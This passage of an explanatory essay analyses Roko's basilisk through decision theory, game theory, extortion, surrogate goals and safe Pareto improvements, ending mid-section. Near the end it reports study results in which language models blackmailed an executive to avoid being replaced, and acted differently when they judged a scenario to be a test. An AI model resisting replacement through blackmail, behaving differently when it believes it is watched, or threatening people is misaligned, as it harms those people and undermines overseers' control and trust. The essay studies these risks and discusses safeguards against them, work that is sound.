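Another remedy is to ignore very small probabilities. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* argues that there may be a principled reason to do this, but concedes that the choice of threshold is still somewhat arbitrary. The threshold would have to be above one in a million to dismiss Roko's threat in the example, but *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* observes that people routinely insure against risks of that size or take steps to prevent them. If eight billion people each ignored a one-in-a-million risk of death, about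 8,000 would die. A threshold of one in a trillion would preserve ordinary caution, but the target would then have to show that the threat was less likely than that. Roko's own estimate of 1 in 500 is far above any sensible threshold.

The remaining option is to accept the result and pay. Philosophers call this fanaticism, the view that a tiny chance of something enormously valuable can be better than any modest good that is certain. A fanatic who accepted the numbers in the example would help the agent, but would have to switch sides if a new estimate put r slightly above p. Anyone who could describe a worse punishment without making it proportionately less believable could redirect the fanatic's money again. Yudkowsky wrote that he would sooner doubt his understanding of rationality than give the mugger five dollars.

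Beckstead and Thomas (2024), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show why every remedy has a drawback. In their story, God gives a dying person a ticket. Suppose it guarantees one more happy year, and the person can repeatedly exchange it for a ticket with 99% of the previous chance of winning and a prize 1,000 times larger. Each exchange looks like an improvement, but after 1,375 exchanges the chance of winning anything is below one in a million.

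Someone who prefers the last ticket to the guaranteed year has what Beckstead and Thomas call a reckless theory. Someone who refuses one of the exchanges has a timid theory, which can permit passing up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. The only other choice is to accept every exchange but deny that the last ticket is better than the first. That means giving up transitivity, the principle that a ticket which is better than a second ticket is also better than any ticket worse than the second.

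Both bounded utility and thresholds lead to timidity. Tomi Francis's *Summary* of the paper gives everyday examples of timidity and the opposite extreme. One person stays at home and runs out of toilet paper for fear of being run over, while another borrows £20,000 from a loan shark to pay for a party in case tomorrow's lottery ticket wins. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* still defends a threshold, on the grounds that a series of trades, each attractive on its own, can turn anyone into a fanatic.

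*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024) draws a different lesson from the paradox. It holds that formal decision theory fails when values are huge, and that people can sometimes depart from it without being irrational, as they managed without it for most of history. On this view, a target can refuse to pay without first finding the mistake in the calculation. But it is hard to tell when the theory has failed, because people also need to compare small chances of great harm when they decide about vaccines, dams and nuclear weapons.

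## Is the threat a reason to build the agent or to refuse?

The agent can punish people only if people build it, so the chance of its arrival depends on what they do, unlike the chance of an earthquake. Whether the threat gives a person a reason to help therefore depends partly on what that person expects everyone else to do.

### A game with ten people

Suppose that ten people believe, correctly, that a certain future agent would punish non-helpers. Each decides, without seeing the others' choices, whether to contribute to building it. Each contributor loses 10, and the project succeeds if at least six people contribute. If it succeeds, everyone who did not contribute loses 100. The table shows who would gain by changing their choice if nobody else changed theirs.

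| Number who contribute | Does the project succeed? | Who would gain by switching alone? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | Nobody |
| 1 to 5 | No | Each contributor, by saving 10 |
| 6 | Yes | Each contributor, by making the project fail, and each non-contributor, by losing 10 instead of 100 |
| 7 to 9 | Yes | Each non-contributor, by losing 10 instead of 100 |
| 10 | Yes | Nobody |

The only stable outcomes are that all ten contribute and that nobody does. Each person loses 10 if all ten contribute and nothing if nobody does, so all ten prefer that nobody contributes. If they all contribute anyway, each contributes for protection from an agent that will exist only because they all contribute.

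An individual can still have good reason to contribute. If there is more than a 10% chance that at least six of the other nine will contribute, refusing has an expected loss of more than 10. The chance is that high if each of the others independently has slightly more than a 40% chance of contributing. If the punishment were a loss of 1,000,000 instead of 100, a chance of about 7% each would be enough. A severe threat could therefore lead ten people to build something none of them wants, because each suspects the others will give in.

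Any five of them can prevent this by agreeing to refuse, since that leaves only five possible contributors. None of the five would gain by breaking the agreement if the other four kept it.

Roko imagined a benevolent agent, so the game should also include the good it would do. Suppose everyone gains 50 if the project succeeds. Without the threat, the outcome is stable only when nobody contributes or exactly six people do. Each of the six gets 40 but would get nothing by dropping out, because the project would fail. The other four get 50 without contributing.

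With the threat, the stable outcomes are again all ten contributing and nobody contributing. If all ten contribute, they get 40 each, or 400 in total, compared with 440 when only six contributed, because the threat added four contributions that the project did not need. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* adds that a future with such an agent is unappealing even for the people it spares. If living under a torturer cancelled the benefit of 50, everyone would again prefer that nobody contributed.

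The threat also does nothing to get the project started. When nobody else is contributing, a person who refuses is in no danger, and a person who contributes loses 10. The threat gives people another reason to help only if they think the others may well build the agent without them.

The popular version of Roko's argument assumes this. In a 2018 episode of the HBO comedy *Silicon Valley*, described in RationalWiki's article, the character Gilfoyle decides to work on an AI because of the basilisk. He assumes that the rise of an all-powerful AI is inevitable, which in the ten-person game amounts to assuming that at least six of the other nine will contribute.

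### Punishment and free riders

The requirement of exactly six contributions makes the threat look more wasteful than it might be. Each gift to a research project may instead slightly raise the project's chance of success. Suppose each of the ten contributions adds 10 percentage points to the chance that the agent will exist, and everyone still gains 50 if it does. A contribution costs the giver 10 and raises the giver's expected gain by only 5, but it raises the group's total expected gain by 50. Without a threat, nobody contributes and everyone gets nothing, whereas each would get 40 if all ten contributed.

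Economists call this a free-rider problem, because each person would like to enjoy the benefit while others contribute. Governments often solve such problems by taxing everyone and penalising people who don't pay, and the agent's threat could work in the same way. If the other nine contribute, someone who refuses has a 90% chance of gaining 50 but losing 100, an expected loss of 45, while someone who contributes gains 40. Contributing is better for anyone who is sure that at least one other person will contribute. If everyone does, the agent never punishes anybody and all ten are better off than they would have been without the threat, so they might even vote for the threat in advance.

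This is the best case for punishment, and it extends to contributions with very small effects. Suppose a contribution leaves the giver worse off by 10 but raises the agent's chance of existing by one in a billion, and eight billion people would each gain 50 if it existed. The expected benefit to humanity is then 400, while the giver's own share is almost nothing. Roko made a similar calculation when someone objected that even a one-in-a-billion probability was too high for his AI. According to RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, he replied that 10^50 lives were at stake, so the gain from each percentage point of risk reduction could make up for even so low a probability. This is the reasoning of Pascal's mugging, and it is open to the same doubts.

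A simple calculation shows why Roko thought the punishment could be unjust and still be what a utilitarian would choose. If the agent could save 150,000 lives a day, a threat that brought it into existence a week earlier would save about a million lives. A utilitarian who considered one person's torture as bad as 1,000 deaths would accept the torture of up to about 1,000 people to save them.

The science fiction writer Charles Stross objects that if such an AI developed by repeatedly improving an early "seed" program, people living now would have only an indirect part in creating it. According to RationalWiki, he compares blaming one of them for its late arrival to punishing Hitler's great-great-grandmother for not foreseeing what her descendants would do. This is a good reason to deny that non-helpers deserve punishment, but it matters less to the case for deterrence, because a tiny effect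 can be important if enough people benefit.

The comparison with taxes also fails because the penalties differ so much in severity. Tax authorities do not need to torture anyone, and in the last version of the game a penalty of 6 would be enough to keep each person contributing if the other nine did. Roko's agent would need a much harsher penalty because its targets have so little reason to believe its threat. If they thought there was a 1% chance that it would carry out the threat, the penalty would have to be more than about 560.

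People also owe a tax whether or not they have thought about what it pays for, whereas Roko's agent would spare anyone who had never heard of existential risks. People who had heard of them would therefore have a reason not to tell their friends, which is a serious drawback for a cause that depends on informed supporters.

In December 2010, a LessWrong user called waitingforgodel compared a real threat to a law. The user had vowed to increase existential risk by 0.0001% whenever the site's moderators censored a post or comment. According to RationalWiki's article, the plan was to email right-wing bloggers in the hope of provoking harmful regulation. In *How To Lose 100 Karma In 6 Hours*, the user argued that this was not blackmail, since blackmail is fundamentally a one-off affair, while laws change the structure of people's payoffs to influence what they do.

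But a racketeer who collects money every week also changes the structure of people's payoffs. Taxpayers in a democracy can at least vote on the rules and appeal penalties. Nobody had given waitingforgodel any authority over the moderators, and the extra risk would have fallen on everyone alive. Yudkowsky did not give in to the threat. Roko's non-helpers likewise never agreed to the agent's terms and cannot change them. The ten people in the game might have agreed, because they all gained, but an agent cannot assume that real people would have consented to torture.

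### Threats that create opponents

People who dislike a threat can work against the agent as well as refuse to help it, as Roko did when he sided with the imagined mob with pitchforks. Suppose the agent would have a 40% chance of existing if people expected it to spare everyone. If they expected it to punish non-helpers, frightened donors would add 2 percentage points to that chance and opponents would remove 5, leaving 37%. An agent that wants to exist would then do better with a policy of not threatening anyone.

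These numbers are invented. The threat would help the agent if donors made more difference than opponents. But one opponent can sometimes undo a great deal of help, for example by persuading a legislature to ban the project or its best programmers to resign. If an average opponent cancels out the help of 20 donors, the threat backfires unless more than 95% of the people who react to it become donors.

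Yudkowsky has argued that rational agents should oppose anyone who uses this sort of threat. In a remark about commitment races, quoted in the Alignment Forum's article on the basilisk, he discusses "utility-function inverters", agents that threaten to bring about the opposite of what others value. He thinks people should want to destroy such agents, because otherwise the world could fill up with them, but should not make the same kind of threat in return. A target who agreed with him would fight an AI project that made a credible threat of torture, even if they might have ignored a harmless one.

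Promising a reward would create fewer enemies than threatening punishment, and it could also persuade the first person to contribute. In the game where each contribution adds 10 percentage points, a reward of more than 50 would make contributing worthwhile even for someone who expected to be the only contributor. No threat could do this, however severe, because if nobody contributed, the agent would never exist to carry it out. But the agent would have to reward everyone who helped, whereas it would never have to carry out a threat that everyone obeyed. Once it existed, it would also have as little reason to give rewards as to punish.

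There is little evidence on whether people would respond more to threats or to rewards. A commenter on *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* claimed that nobody had changed their investment in beneficial AI because of Roko's threat. However, the commenter had met two people who, independently of Roko's idea, had come to hope that a future AI would reward them for projects that made its creation more likely. These are one person's impressions, and two people are too few to show that rewards work better.

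The backfire argument, like the threat itself, works only if donors and opponents are responding to the agent's real policy. If they are responding to a punisher they have imagined, the agent's chance of existing is 37% whatever its real policy is. The agent then has no reason to punish, but choosing not to punish would not recover the lost three percentage points either.

The agent's designers can study its design and, eventually, its code, so they are the people most likely to discover that it would punish non-helpers. They can respond by building something else. Suppose the threat would raise the agent's chance of existing from 40% to 42% if the designers kept the design. If there is more than about a 5% chance that the threat will make them abandon it, the threat makes the agent less likely to exist.

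### What the designers would do

Yudkowsky said that he would respond this way. In a Reddit comment quoted in RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, he put the probability that a Friendly AI would torture people for not helping it exist at about zero. "Friendly" was his term for an AI that reliably preserves what humans value. If he had ever expected a particular design to behave like that, he wrote, "I would just build a different AI instead".

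Roko and Yudkowsky both thought that designers should reject an agent that would torture people who hadn't helped create it. They disagreed about whether an agent pursuing CEV, Yudkowsky's proposed goal for a benevolent AI, would do this. Roko wrote that punishing donors who gave too little seemed to be what CEV "might do if it were an acausal decision-maker". Yudkowsky later said it had been obvious to him that no agent pursuing CEV would do so, and he called the part about CEV a red herring.

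The 2004 proposal partly supports him. In it, Yudkowsky distinguished the "human", what people are, from the "humane", what they wish they were, and he wanted the AI to respect the wish to be humane. Few people wish to become someone who would torture others for keeping part of their income. A strong and clear preference held by 10% of humanity might also outweigh a weak and muddled one held by 60%. Non-helpers would presumably object very strongly, and their wishes would count too.

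A defender of Roko could reply that people often approve of penalties, including ones that might apply to themselves, as when voters support fines and prison sentences for tax evaders. The better-informed selves whose wishes a CEV agent follows might likewise accept the free-rider argument, because a million lives are at stake every week.

Yudkowsky's proposal also addresses this: the further an extrapolated wish is from what people today could understand, the less it should count as a reason for the AI to do something, although it can still be a good reason to prevent something. He imagined an 80% chance that humanity's distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could grasp. The AI should not fill people's lives with cheesecake on that basis, but it probably should stop them from destroying the cheesecake they have. If humanity's wishes were too chaotic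 to extrapolate, a young AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or else suspend itself or shut down, rather than guess.

These passages describe what Yudkowsky wanted a CEV agent to do, but nobody can test whether one would do it, because nobody has written a program that extrapolates people's wishes. His argument is also stronger against torture than against mild penalties, since people might agree on reflection that those who paid for the agent should be the first to benefit from it. But a mild penalty is a weaker threat. If non-helpers in the first ten-person game lost 20 instead of 100, contributing would be worthwhile only for someone who thought there was more than a 50% chance that at least six others would contribute.

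### If other people would build it anyway

Designers who choose a different AI control only their own project. Suppose, in the first ten-person game, a separate group has a 30% chance of building the same punishing agent even if all ten refuse. Each of the ten then has an expected loss of at least 30 if they refuse and loses 10 if they contribute, so each does better to contribute whatever the others do. Refusal by everyone is no longer stable once the other group's chance of success is above 10%.

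This calculation includes only the losses of the ten people in the game. Suppose another 1,000 people know about the agent and will not contribute, so each of them would also lose 100 if it existed. The ten could contribute to the agent, do nothing, or spend 10 each on opposing the other group trying to build it. The table assumes their opposition would reduce that group's chance of success to 5%.

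| What the ten people do | Chance that the agent will exist | Expected loss for each of the ten | Expected loss for the 1,000 others together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 30% | 30 | 30,000 |
| Contribute | 100% | 10 | 100,000 |
| Oppose it | 5% | 15 | 5,000 |

Contributing is still best for the ten people. Compared with doing nothing, it saves them 200 in total but increases the others' expected losses by 70,000. Opposing the agent is slightly worse for the ten than contributing and far better for everyone else, so a person who gives any real weight to strangers has good reason to oppose it. This would change if opposition had no effect and the agent was almost certain to exist anyway. Contributing would then do little harm to others, but it would also do little for the agent.

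People at the Singularity Institute had another reason to keep building, because stopping might have made it more likely that someone else would build a dangerous AI first. But they could reject a design that punishes people and still work on a benevolent AI. If the benevolent AI came first, it might even protect people from threats. In his angry 2010 reply, which the Alignment Forum reproduces, Yudkowsky suggested having a Friendly AI cancel out the effects of anything people had done because of real blackmail, so that no superintelligence would have a motive to try it.

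### When the threat is not credible

The calculations so far have assumed that the agent would carry out its threat. If it would not, targets have no reason to appease it, but Roko's objection to building it no longer applies either. An agent that punished nobody and saved 150,000 lives a day would be well worth building. In *xkcd on the AI box experiment*, a LessWrong discussion from November 2014, one commenter told a worried reader that anyone who accepts Yudkowsky's near-zero probability is already safe, because the agent does not exist. Someone who accepts that probability also has almost no reason to reject CEV for fear that it would lead to torture.

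The possibility of rival agents that punish different people weakens the case for helping to build an agent, but not the case for refusing. To have a reason to help, a target needs to know whom the agent would punish, and rival agents make this very hard to judge. Designers deciding whether to build an agent do not need to know this, because an agent that tortured its helpers would be just as bad to build as one that tortured non-helpers.

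We have good reason to expect an agent that reasons well to spare people if it would gain nothing by hurting them. But its designers might mistakenly give it a flawed decision theory that leads it to carry out pointless threats. The designers can look for such a flaw, which is impossible for a target who has only imagined the agent.

How much a small chance of punishment should matter to them depends on how much harm the punishment would do. Suppose six of the ten people contribute to a beneficial agent without any threat, and the group gains 440 in total. There is still a small chance that the agent will punish the four who did not contribute. The table shows when building it still has a positive expected value for the group.

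| Loss for each person the agent punishes | Building is worthwhile if the chance of punishment is |
|---|---|
| 100 | at any level |
| 10,000 | below 1.1% |
| 1,000,000 | below 0.011% |

Roko later put the probability of the danger he had in mind at 1 in 500. At that probability, building the agent would be worthwhile if each victim lost 10,000, but not if each lost 1,000,000.

A chance of punishment too small to justify abandoning a design can still justify examining it. With a loss of 10,000 for each victim and a 1 in 500 chance of punishment, the expected loss from punishment is 80. Suppose an examination imposes a loss of 20 on the group and would detect nine out of ten designs that punish people. It would prevent an expected loss of 72, so it is worth doing. If the group finds nothing wrong, the chance of punishment falls to about 1 in 5,000. A second, independent examination of the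 same quality would then prevent an expected loss of only about 7, so it would not be worth losing another 20.

If the harm is large enough, the same arithmetic would justify many more examinations, much as it led the target in Pascal's mugging to keep paying. But each examination gives the designers new evidence about the agent they are building, whereas someone who pays a mugger learns nothing about whether his threat was real. A clean result also makes the next examination less valuable.

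In 2010 a CEV agent existed only as a proposal, so nobody could examine one, and changing its goal would have taken very little work. Even a weak suspicion that such an agent might torture people could therefore justify Roko's request for a different goal, provided that the replacement did not create worse problems.

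## How to design an agent that does not threaten

Roko asked for a goal under which an agent could not use negative incentives on people who reduce existential risks. A ban on all negative incentives would go too far, because the agent could not then fine a polluter or stop buying from a supplier who cheated it. Designers therefore first have to decide which negative incentives to exclude.

### What counts as a threat

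In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann distinguishes extortion from trade and retaliation. In trade, both sides change what they do, and both end up better off than by default. An extortionist threatens to leave someone worse off than by default unless they hand over something, such as money or time, and usually gains nothing by carrying out the threat. Retaliation hurts both sides, but it responds to harmful or uncooperative behavior by the other side.

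These definitions need a baseline, because payoffs alone are not enough to distinguish trade from extortion. Suppose Alice owns the only well in a desert and charges Bob $1,000 for water that is worth $10,000 to him. Bob is $9,000 better off if he pays than if he refuses. The same is true if Bob has $10,000 and Alice will destroy it unless he gives her $1,000. But if Alice had ignored him, Bob would have had no water in the first case and would have kept all his money in the second. Baumann suggests that the baseline could be what an agent would have done if it were just maximising its own utility, but he admits that this is vague.

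The same policy can change category when the baseline changes:

| Policy | It is extortion if | It is something else if |
|---|---|---|
| Fine people who fail to rescue a stranger | the state would otherwise have left them alone | people owe each other rescue, which makes the fine retaliation |
| Give 50 to helpers and nothing to non-helpers | the agent would otherwise have given everyone 50 | the agent would otherwise have given nobody anything, which makes the 50 a payment in a trade |
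| Torture non-helpers | the agent would otherwise have left them alone | people owed the agent their help, which makes the torture retaliation |

Baumann thinks rescue laws are technically extortion if a pure egoist would by default walk past an emergency, but that people accept them because they make the average person better off. Roko's defender could use the free-rider argument to make the same claim for punishing non-helpers. But anyone might need rescuing, and the penalty under a rescue law is public. Roko's punishment would fall on a small group, most of whom had no way of knowing whether it was real, and the rest of humanity would benefit only if the threat made the agent arrive sooner.

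The second row matters most for a benevolent agent. An agent that pursued CEV would presumably improve everyone's life by default, so leaving out non-helpers would be a penalty, even if its designers called it a reward for helpers.

Designers could require the agent to treat people who knew about it and did not help at least as well as people who had never heard of it, who were safe in Roko's scheme. This baseline avoids arguments about what people owed. Designers could test it by changing only the entry "knew and did not help" in one person's record to "never heard of it" and comparing what the agent does. The rule has to cover the punishment itself, because a ban on making threats would not affect Roko's agent, which never sends anyone a message. It also needs a minimum standard of treatment for everyone, or an agent could comply by mistreating both groups.

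### Values that protect non-helpers

One approach is to give the agent values that count harm to non-helpers as bad. A utilitarian agent already does this, and Roko's worry was that the benefits of frightening people would outweigh the harm. The two-step game shows how much the weight matters. Suppose the agent counts each unit that a target loses through punishment as w units of its own. Punishing a non-helper then lowers its payoff by 1 + 100w. If targets correctly foresee the agent's policy and a proportion p of them give in, an updateless agent does better by punishing when

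50p > (1 − p) × (1 + 100w).

| Weight on the target's loss (w) | Punishing is the better policy if the proportion who give in is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% |
| 1 | 66.9% |
| 10 | 95.2% |

Even an agent that cares ten times as much about a target's loss as about its own would adopt the threat if nearly everyone gave in, because it would then rarely have to punish anyone. A strict prohibition on threats removes this possibility, but the agent would obey it even when an exception would save many lives.

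A prohibition also covers only the harms its designers described. An agent forbidden to hurt people who did not help create it might still put them last in every queue for medical treatment. Designers could detect this by changing the record of whether a person helped and comparing waiting times, but they might not think to check waiting times, and they can never compare everything.

Caring about people also gives other agents something to threaten. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann considers an AI that controls valuable resources and has learned what humans want. Another AI might try to extort those resources by threatening to kill people, since that would be among the most effective ways to violate human preferences.

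### Commitments that start at creation

Designers could also change how the agent makes decisions without changing its values. It would choose policies and honour commitments only from the moment of its creation, and treat everything that people did or predicted before then as fixed. It would therefore spare non-helpers in the two-step game. It could still keep its promises to people it met later and cooperate with its copies.

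The agent would have no obvious reason to remove this restriction. By the time it could rewrite its code, it would conclude that no rewrite could affect what people had already done. A CDT agent free to modify itself would adopt roughly the same rule, which is why it remains exposed to retro blackmail.

The rule would also prevent some useful bargains with the past. Suppose the agent wants to offer 15 to each person who helps create it. A target who trusted the offer would lose 10 by helping and get 15 later, and the agent would gain 50 − 15 = 35. But once the agent exists, it already has the help, so it keeps the 15. A target who foresees this does not help, and both get nothing. The designers could recover some of these bargains by publishing a list of promises that the agent must keep and including only promises of benefits.

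It isn't always clear when an agent begins to exist. Developers train a system in stages, copy it and replace it with a successor. If the third version sees itself as a continuation of the first, it may act on a threat the first version made against people who would not help build the third. The designers would have to exclude inherited threats explicitly. The rule also doesn't protect people who are alive after the agent is created, because the agent can threaten them in the ordinary way.

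Two versions of Newcomb's problem can test whether an agent applies the rule correctly, provided that it acts as it answers. In the first, the predictor fills the boxes before the agent exists, using the designers' plans, and the agent should take both boxes. In the second, the predictor examines the finished agent the day before it chooses, and the agent should take only one box.

Leaving mistakes for a more capable agent to correct would be risky. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies how to prevent conflict between powerful AIs, notes in its 2026 research agenda that attitudes to decision theory are not self-correcting. An agent judges any proposed change to its decision theory by the theory it already has, so early choices by humans or AIs could influence much later systems.

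### Rewards in place of punishments

If designers want an agent to encourage help, they can let it reward helpers and forbid it to punish anyone. They cannot leave the choice to the agent, because it may gain more by threatening. If the same proportion p of targets would help in response to either a reward or a threat, the agent gets an average of 35p by offering a reward of 15, and 50p − (1 − p) by threatening. The threat gains it more whenever p is above 6.25%.

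An agent restricted to rewards could still punish people by lowering the baseline. For example, it might take 50 units from everyone and return them only to helpers as a "reward". To prevent this, the designers would have to fix in advance how the agent treats people who have never heard of it, and check that the reward scheme does not make those people worse off. A scheme that rewards helpers generously might fail this check, because it leaves fewer resources for everyone else.

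A promise of reward can also do harm even when it attracts help. It might persuade people to hurry a project they would otherwise have examined more carefully, and the reward would go mostly to those who had money to give. A small fixed reward would reduce both problems but attract less help.

### Refusing other agents' threats

An agent that never threatens may still meet others that do. Firm refusal discourages any threatener who can foresee it, and Baumann notes that threats would be pointless in a population of agents who never gave in and were quick to punish extortion. But people find such policies hard to keep. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, he writes that the major Western powers signed a G8 commitment not to pay ransoms to terrorists, but that only the United States and Britain stick to it.

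Refusing to give in does not prevent the harm if the threatener carries out the threat anyway. A strong commitment to refuse may even give threateners a reason to punish the agent that made it, to discourage others from making the same commitment. A policy of punishing extortionists also needs a reliable way to recognise extortion. An agent that thought people owed it their help could describe its torture of non-helpers as a response to their wrongdoing rather than as extortion.

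Language models show how hard it can be to identify a real threat. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) reports preliminary experiments in which some models seemed inclined never to give in to threats. But even strong models often gave in to pointless threats, which would not have harmed anyone the model represented, as readily as to real ones. The researchers suspected that training text contains few pointless threats, so models learn to assume that a threatener has chosen something the victim cares about. A test of refusal should therefore include real threats, pointless threats and ordinary offers of trade.

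### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is an extra goal that an agent adopts so that others will threaten that goal instead of what the agent originally cared about. This reduces the damage when someone carries out a threat. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, Baumann first wrote about it publicly in 2017, and Yudkowsky independently considered something similar.

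In Baumann's example, Alice cares about money but cares much more about staying alive, so Bob could demand money by threatening to kill her. She changes her goals so that she also cares strongly that no platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across ever exists. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere. Alice may still pay him, but if she refuses and he carries out the threat, he only makes a harmless metal sphere.

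A surrogate goal works only if Bob believes that Alice really cares about the sphere. Once she has made the change, she has a reason to hide it, because Bob can use it to extort money from her. It is therefore easier for her to announce the change beforehand. Designers could avoid this problem by giving an AI its surrogate goal from the start and letting others inspect it.

The new goal should also have no effect on the rest of Alice's life. Platinum spheres of that exact size almost never occur, so she can usually ignore them. Baumann prefers a goal that becomes active only when someone makes a threat, although this again requires a way to tell threats from trade. He also suggests making Alice dislike bigger spheres more, because someone who wanted to make a stronger threat might otherwise threaten her life as well.

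The sphere should leave threatening Alice as attractive as it was before. If it makes threats more attractive, she will face more of them, but if it makes them less attractive, threateners may act against her original goals to discourage others from adopting the same trick. The right balance can change, for instance if new mining technology makes platinum cheap.

Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that private information makes the balance harder to find. His *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) models a threatener who knows better than the target how much he would lose by carrying out each threat. Suppose that any threatener would lose 5 by making the sphere. Half of all threateners would lose 4 by carrying out the original threat and half would lose 6, but Alice cannot tell which half Bob belongs to. Those who would lose only 4 will still threaten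 her life. If she chooses a surrogate that a threatener would lose only 3 by thwarting, they will all switch to it, but every threatener will then lose less by carrying out a threat against her.

Yudkowsky thought the idea failed because the agent would not want to keep its new goal. Once Alice really cares about platinum spheres, she has a reason to protect them with another surrogate, or to remove the goal so that nobody can threaten it. Baumann replies that she could also come to value keeping her modified goals. An updateless agent would not need to modify itself, since it could follow a policy of responding to threats against the spheres as if it cared about them.

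None of this would help a person worried by Roko's post. Baumann doubts that people can deliberately change their goals in this way, and a future agent that had already decided to hurt somebody could ignore the surrogate goal. The technique is meant for AIs that can inspect one another and may face threats from other AIs.

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues tested whether language models could behave as if they had a surrogate goal. They wrote 101 scenarios in which someone threatens a person the model represents. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spend money spreading rumours about a restaurant owner's business unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money instead. The model should give in to both threats equally often.

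The researchers compared a simple instruction with three other methods. The first was further training on example responses. The second used separate prompts to detect a surrogate threat, translate it into the ordinary one and respond to the translation without the surrogate threat in the prompt. The third added training for the translation step to the second method. All three matched the model's ordinary responses much better than the simple instruction did.

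The study also included 1,216 situations where money might burn but nobody was making a threat. Separate prompts changed the models' behaviour by about 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for the further-trained models and more than 10 for the simple instruction when the models could not reason in writing first. The study tested older models, such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and only as targets of threats. It shows that designers can produce the required responses in simple cases where the ordinary threat is easy to identify. It did not test whether a real threatener would believe in the surrogate goal and switch to threatening that instead.

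### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are one example of a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents bargain that leaves none of them worse off, however they would otherwise have bargained. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) illustrates this with two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each country appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert. If both demand it with armies, they go to war.

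The countries agree beforehand to send only unarmed leaders. They also tell their commissions to treat a clash between the leaders' demands as if it were as bad as war. The table gives the first country's payoff first.

| What the commissions choose | Payoffs with armies | Payoffs the commissions are told to use | Real payoffs without armies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
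| First demands, second refrains | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| First refrains, second demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both refrain | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same strategic problem as before, so they should make the same choices. The only real difference is that a clash now gives each country a payoff of 1 instead of −3. If each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time, the chance of a clash is 1/16 and each country's average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1. Even without knowing that probability, the countries can see that the agreement cannot make either of them worse off.

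The argument assumes that the commissions play games with the same structure in the same way, and that they never choose an option when another is better whatever the opponent does. Each country must also make its instruction conditional on the other giving the same one. Otherwise, one country could send its army against an unarmed opponent.

It may be hard to prove that a commission follows the invented payoffs, especially if its members care about the true ones. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) therefore uses promises that others can check afterwards. In its example, two countries dispute a seaway, and war would bring each of them −10. They write their moves on paper, reveal them together, and then do whatever they promised for that combination. If both have written "send the navy", a lottery might give them an even chance of war or of sharing the seaway,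 which is worth 2 to each. That averages −4. (The paper prints −5.5 for this outcome, but its own formula, 0.6 times the original payoff plus 2, gives −4.) The other three combinations also leave both countries at least as well off as they would have been without the promises.

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, study someone who chooses which game other agents will play but cannot predict which of several stable outcomes they will reach. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, allow the players to destroy some of their own gains, pay each other or make deals with outsiders. In a version of Chicken, two drivers who both refuse to swerve lose 18 in total, while every other outcome gives them 6 in total. Instead of playing the real game, they write down their moves,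 having first sold an outside investor the right to a payment if both write "dare". If both do, they choose a safe outcome and pay the investor the 24 they have saved. They keep the sale price as profit. Because of the payment, the paper game is as risky for them as the real one, so they have no new reason to be reckless.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also generated random two-player games with three to nine options per player, 50,000 for each number of options. Paper games with payments between players produced safe improvements much more often than earlier methods. But payments generally made it harder to agree on which improvement to use, because they let one player gain at the other's expense.

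Agents might therefore fail to adopt an improvement that would benefit all of them. The Center on Long-Term Risk adds that an agent may demand more once it expects conflict to do little damage, so others will want proof that its demands have not increased. Early decisions could also rule out these methods. For example, a developer might forbid its AI to change its values without human approval, which would prevent the AI from adopting a surrogate goal when no human was available. The Center plans to test whether current models recommend such commitments.

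### Threats by present language models

Self-preservation is one obvious motive for a language model to threaten people, and developers' published rules forbid it. OpenAI's Model Spec bars the company's models from adopting self-preservation or shutdown avoidance as goals of their own. Anthropic's constitution for Claude (2026) lets the model object to an instruction or decline it, but not resist shutdown or retraining.

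Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models from several developers in *Agentic Misalignment*, a study published by Anthropic. In one scenario, the model managed email for a fictional company. It read that an executive was about to replace it with a system with a different aim, and that he was having an affair. The researchers deliberately left it few ways to prevent the replacement other than blackmail. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

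Anthropic reported in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) that none of its models since Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had resorted to blackmail in this evaluation. That is a large improvement, but newer models may recognise the scenario as a test. In a variant of the original study, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in about 55% of the runs where it concluded the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it concluded it was a test.

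The executive can read the model's message and can still cancel the replacement. If he gives in, the threat has prevented the replacement, so even an agent that follows CDT may have a reason to make such a threat. An agent whose commitments began at its creation could make the same threat, but it could not gain anything comparable by punishing someone for not helping decades earlier.

Testing for that behaviour would require a different experiment. Researchers could put a model in charge of distributing something valuable, and give it records of who had helped to build the model, who had known about the project and done nothing, and who had never heard of it. Nobody in the records would still be able to help, and nobody else would learn of the model's decisions. If a person's share increased when their record was changed from "knew and did not help" to "never heard of it", the model would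 be penalising non-helpers even though it had nothing left to gain by doing so.

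## What the argument did to its readers

People can fear a future agent whether or not it ever exists. In 2010, Roko reported that the idea had given one person at the Singularity Institute terrible nightmares. He offered this as evidence that people could take the punishment seriously enough to be motivated by it. The nightmares are evidence of fear, but they don't show whether the person gave the institute any more money or time.

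### The deletion and the ban

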